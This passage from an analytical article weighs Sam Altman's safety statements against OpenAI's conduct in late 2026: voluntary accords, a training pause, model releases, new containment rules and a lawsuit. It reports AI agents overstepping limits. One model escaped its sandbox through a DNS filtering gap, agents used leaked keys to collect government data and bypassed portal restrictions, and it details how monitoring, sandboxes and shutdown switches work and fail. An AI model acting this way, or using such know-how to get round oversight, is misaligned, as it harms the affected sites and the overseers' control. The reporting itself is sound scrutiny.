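The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Shontell had suggested similar meetings to Altman 18 days earlier. The president attended the companies' first discussion, so the accord may have eased their worries about antitrust law, but it gave them no exemption. Mascellino reports that it also created no new regulatory requirements.

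Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), he also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but under the four layers each company mostly polices itself. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. An internal team is of limited use if executives can ignore it, so the outside auditor and the board committee are the more important additions.

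None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it sets no date for them.

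### The Paris Call

More governments backed the next agreement, but fewer of OpenAI's strongest competitors did. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About 50 people joined by video, including Altman, Amodei and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

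The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. It describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

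The Canadian version of the text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". This would help companies that need to know whether their rivals are keeping a promise, but the signatories did not create an inspectorate to carry it out.

The developers' two fairly definite commitments are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The second covers unreleased models like the one behind the Hugging Face incident.

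Other commitments are easier to avoid. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence contains a second "as appropriate". They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires little in a country that has none. The signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

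The declaration does not limit the pace of development either. A company with a working shutdown switch can stop a dangerous training run, but the signatories did not agree on how dangerous a run must be before anyone has to stop it. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

Proposals for actual limits came from individual companies. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a possible law that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He said Anthropic had begun working with its embedded evaluators and had taken first steps towards following his framework voluntarily. In December, OpenAI proposed limiting models by their perplexity. Both proposals were more specific than anything the companies had signed together, but neither bound a competitor.

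OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to sign both the accord and the Paris Call. Google had signed only the accord, so if OpenAI slowed down for six months, Google could keep training at full speed without breaking the accord.

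## What OpenAI did in the three months after the interview

Two days before Altman met Shontell, OpenAI published a firmer commitment than most of what he told her. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". He promised that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and the company had to act on that promise nine days after the interview.

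### The September pause

On 20 September, OpenAI was training an internal research model on an information-search task. The model was not supposed to reach the live internet, so OpenAI sent its traffic to a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). But the model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS) and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS turns website names into numerical addresses. Each lookup sends a small message to another computer, so a network that blocks web pages but allows lookups still has a way out.

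OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The alert came far sooner than in July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, but the response was still too slow. A rule Fortune described in August gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert before pausing the run. If that rule applied here, they took about five times as long as allowed.

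At first OpenAI stopped only the affected run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. This was broader than the August pause. OpenAI later gave the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Those dates seem to include the time when only one run had stopped, so the full pause was probably shorter than eleven days.

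The public learned of the pause just after OpenAI had disclosed a different set of incidents, on Friday 25 September. Over the summer, its agents had used developer keys they found online to collect US government data, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the pause with these incidents, but OpenAI's incident report links it to the DNS escape.

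An incident triggered the pause, not a threshold that OpenAI had set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does include such thresholds. It requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, even if the company never plans to release it. Concern about the Critical threshold had slowed Astra in August, but OpenAI did not cite a capability rating as its reason for the pause in September.

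Even so, the pause followed from an argument OpenAI had made before the run. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," the company wrote. It also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the access, but the first assumption was false, so OpenAI no longer had its justification for the run. Altman's position required OpenAI to stop, and the pause is the closest match between his words and the company's conduct in these three months.

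The end of the pause fits his words less well. Altman had told Shontell that OpenAI needed more progress on monitorability and alignment before it went much further. OpenAI resumed after investigating the gap and adding two independent layers of blocking. It had also promised more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). These steps make it harder for a model to reach the internet, but they don't make it less likely to try. OpenAI did plan to abandon the affected run and start a new one with improvements to alignment.

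On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

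A few days earlier, OpenAI had used the same term, "safety case", for the argument behind the failed run. It evidently had some argument for training its models, but not yet one that other industries would accept. OpenAI ended the pause three days after calling full safety cases an aspiration.

### The "bad things" remark and two calls to leave

Asked on Politico's podcast in October how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" but not catastrophic risks. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes his warning that very tight restrictions could "go horribly wrong" because they would deny people power over their own future.

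On the podcast he was mostly talking about what people would do with AI, such as running scams. When he told Shontell "It all shouldn't happen", he was discussing OpenAI's agents, which had used other people's websites without being asked to. The podcast comment is therefore less of a retreat than it sounds. A society might tolerate some misuse of a helpful product, as it does with telephones, and still expect the manufacturer to control its own machines.

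The distinction is less clear for hacking, because Altman included major hacks among the harms he would accept, and the Hugging Face incident was a hack that did limited damage. It is unclear from his remarks whether he would consider another such hack an acceptable risk.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. The September pause supports the second claim. But a company can stop work after an accident and still have a culture of ignoring warnings beforehand, so the reply does not fully answer his criticism. Robinson's old job gives that criticism some weight, because outsiders rely heavily on OpenAI's safety reports. However, they cannot learn from the word "broken"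 alone which practices had failed.

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. Leaving deprives a company of skilled people and of the good reputation that careful researchers give it. But it also leaves fewer worried people to investigate alerts and argue against a release, and OpenAI's safeguards depend on staff who do both. The case for staying depends on how likely managers are to listen, and OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed warnings before the summer's incidents.

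### The models OpenAI released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, before the interview, and promised to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

More models followed the pause. OpenAI published the safety results for its updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, six days after the pause ended. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a document for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and the announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, dated 5 November. It also lists GPT-6.1 Sol, without a date.

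On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday use. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both went to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers on the same day. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

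Only 75 days separated the two versions of Astra. The lower cost matters because a customer with the same budget could have the new model attempt more than three times as many of these tasks, even if Altman could say that a gain of 5.2 points is not "much further". Cheaper agents also mean that OpenAI has more of them to monitor.

OpenAI's list has Terra and Sol versions of GPT-6.1 but no Astra version, which fits Altman's statement that OpenAI had held that model back. If so, the company gave up one release and was selling a successor by mid-November.

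The company rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. It also rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). That category concerns how much a model can help develop more capable AI. Lehane had written in September that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Astra's "High" rating means that OpenAI was selling a model that could contribute more to AI self-improvement than GPT-6.2 Sol could, but it does not mean that Astra can improve itself without people.

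OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it launched the model. A system card reports how a model performed in tests and what safeguards protect it. A safety case would use those results to argue that the model is safe, and readers could then challenge the weakest step in the argument. The system card covers threat modelling, safeguards and use by staff, so it contains much of the material for a safety case.

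For GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card. The company's Safety page lists nine items between 7 October and 9 November, and none is titled a safety case. OpenAI may have written safety cases for its own use, as it evidently did for the September training run. Outside readers mostly had system cards, which they examined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed the new card section by section within four days.

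### The November rules

On 18 November, the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which brings together the controls it had introduced since the summer. The document divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. OpenAI says it must complete a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage.

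OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, 日本時事新聞 reports. It therefore trains frontier models without internet access, a change Campbell (2026) had reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Three barriers enforce the separation. A sandbox limits the files and tools a model can use, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

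The company gave three reasons for being stricter during research than after release. Research models may not have completed their safety training. Researchers also run larger experiments than customers do, including one in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody reads one by one.

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room, announced on 9 November, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the model, so researchers do not need to put a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining delay, which comes from a temporary record of each model's permission to run.

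This would have helped in September, when the automatic shutdown failed. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order, so if a person took two hours to decide, the job would keep running for those two hours. OpenAI therefore also stops a job automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The remaining weakness is that the monitoring could miss an escape.

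When staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it leaves the isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work to see how the new model behaves. Altman's statements had left it unclear whether internal use needed a safety case, but the new rules require at least a separate review.

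Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews alerts from the period of staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence does not meet its standard. This turns Altman's position into company policy, but the most exact figure in the rules, 35 seconds, is a limit on how long a stop can take once OpenAI has ordered it. It does not set how much risk should lead to the order.

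### Who approves and who checks

Most of the power to delay or stop a release remains inside OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders can examine decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. Altman and his managers therefore judge whether the evidence is strong enough to delay their own products, although the board's committee can halt a release.

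OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman promised to match Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in the pilot. They are to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, discussions with employees, a way of resolving disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

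OpenAI's choice of Transluce is encouraging. In September, Transluce had reported that agents apparently from OpenAI tried to break into a US Department of Education website, a claim OpenAI had not confirmed. A company that wanted only friendly reviewers would probably have chosen someone else. But Transluce's role is to assess models, and OpenAI still decides whether to train or release them.

OpenAI also changed how it decides which incidents to make public. Any employee can now propose one for publication, and the company says it also looks for misaligned behaviour itself. This could prevent another silence like the one over the German wiki. If staff disagree about whether to publish, however, the Safety Advisory Group decides, so a group of company leaders still has the final say. OpenAI's disclosure record before November was poor. TechSpot reported that an agent bypassed restrictions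 on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

OpenAI had described the break-in as a "warning shot", which suggests that the danger became clear only when it happened. California could challenge that view with OpenAI's own account of the incident, in which staff had seen early signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI might argue that those signs did not make an attack on another company predictable. Whether they did may depend on how much its staff understood in May.

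The lawsuit also tests OpenAI's support for regulation in California, because supporting a future rule costs a company less than paying for an earlier failure. In his September statement, Lehane endorsed four state bills, including one to create a process for approving independent AI assessors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. The case concerns OpenAI's conduct in July, so the controls it added afterwards do not settle whether it was careful enough then.

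### Statements and conduct

The table compares what Altman told Shontell with what OpenAI had done by early December. The rule about safety cases is in Fortune's words rather than Altman's.

| Statement from the interview | OpenAI's conduct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI could not "push much further on capabilities" without progress on monitorability and alignment. | It paused work on its most capable models, resumed after strengthening its network controls, and released GPT-6.2 on 17 November. |
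| OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case. | It called full safety cases an aspiration on 28 September, set out safety reviews on 18 November and published a system card for GPT-6.2. |
| OpenAI had discussed more pauses as its models reached new levels of capability. | It paused in September because an agent had escaped onto the internet. |
| Of its agents' activity on outside websites: "It all shouldn't happen." | Another agent reached an outside chatbot nine days later. OpenAI then cut frontier training off from the internet. |
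| Slowing down against investors' interests would be "not a hard decision". | It paused for less than two weeks and released several models by mid-November, so investors did not face a long delay. |
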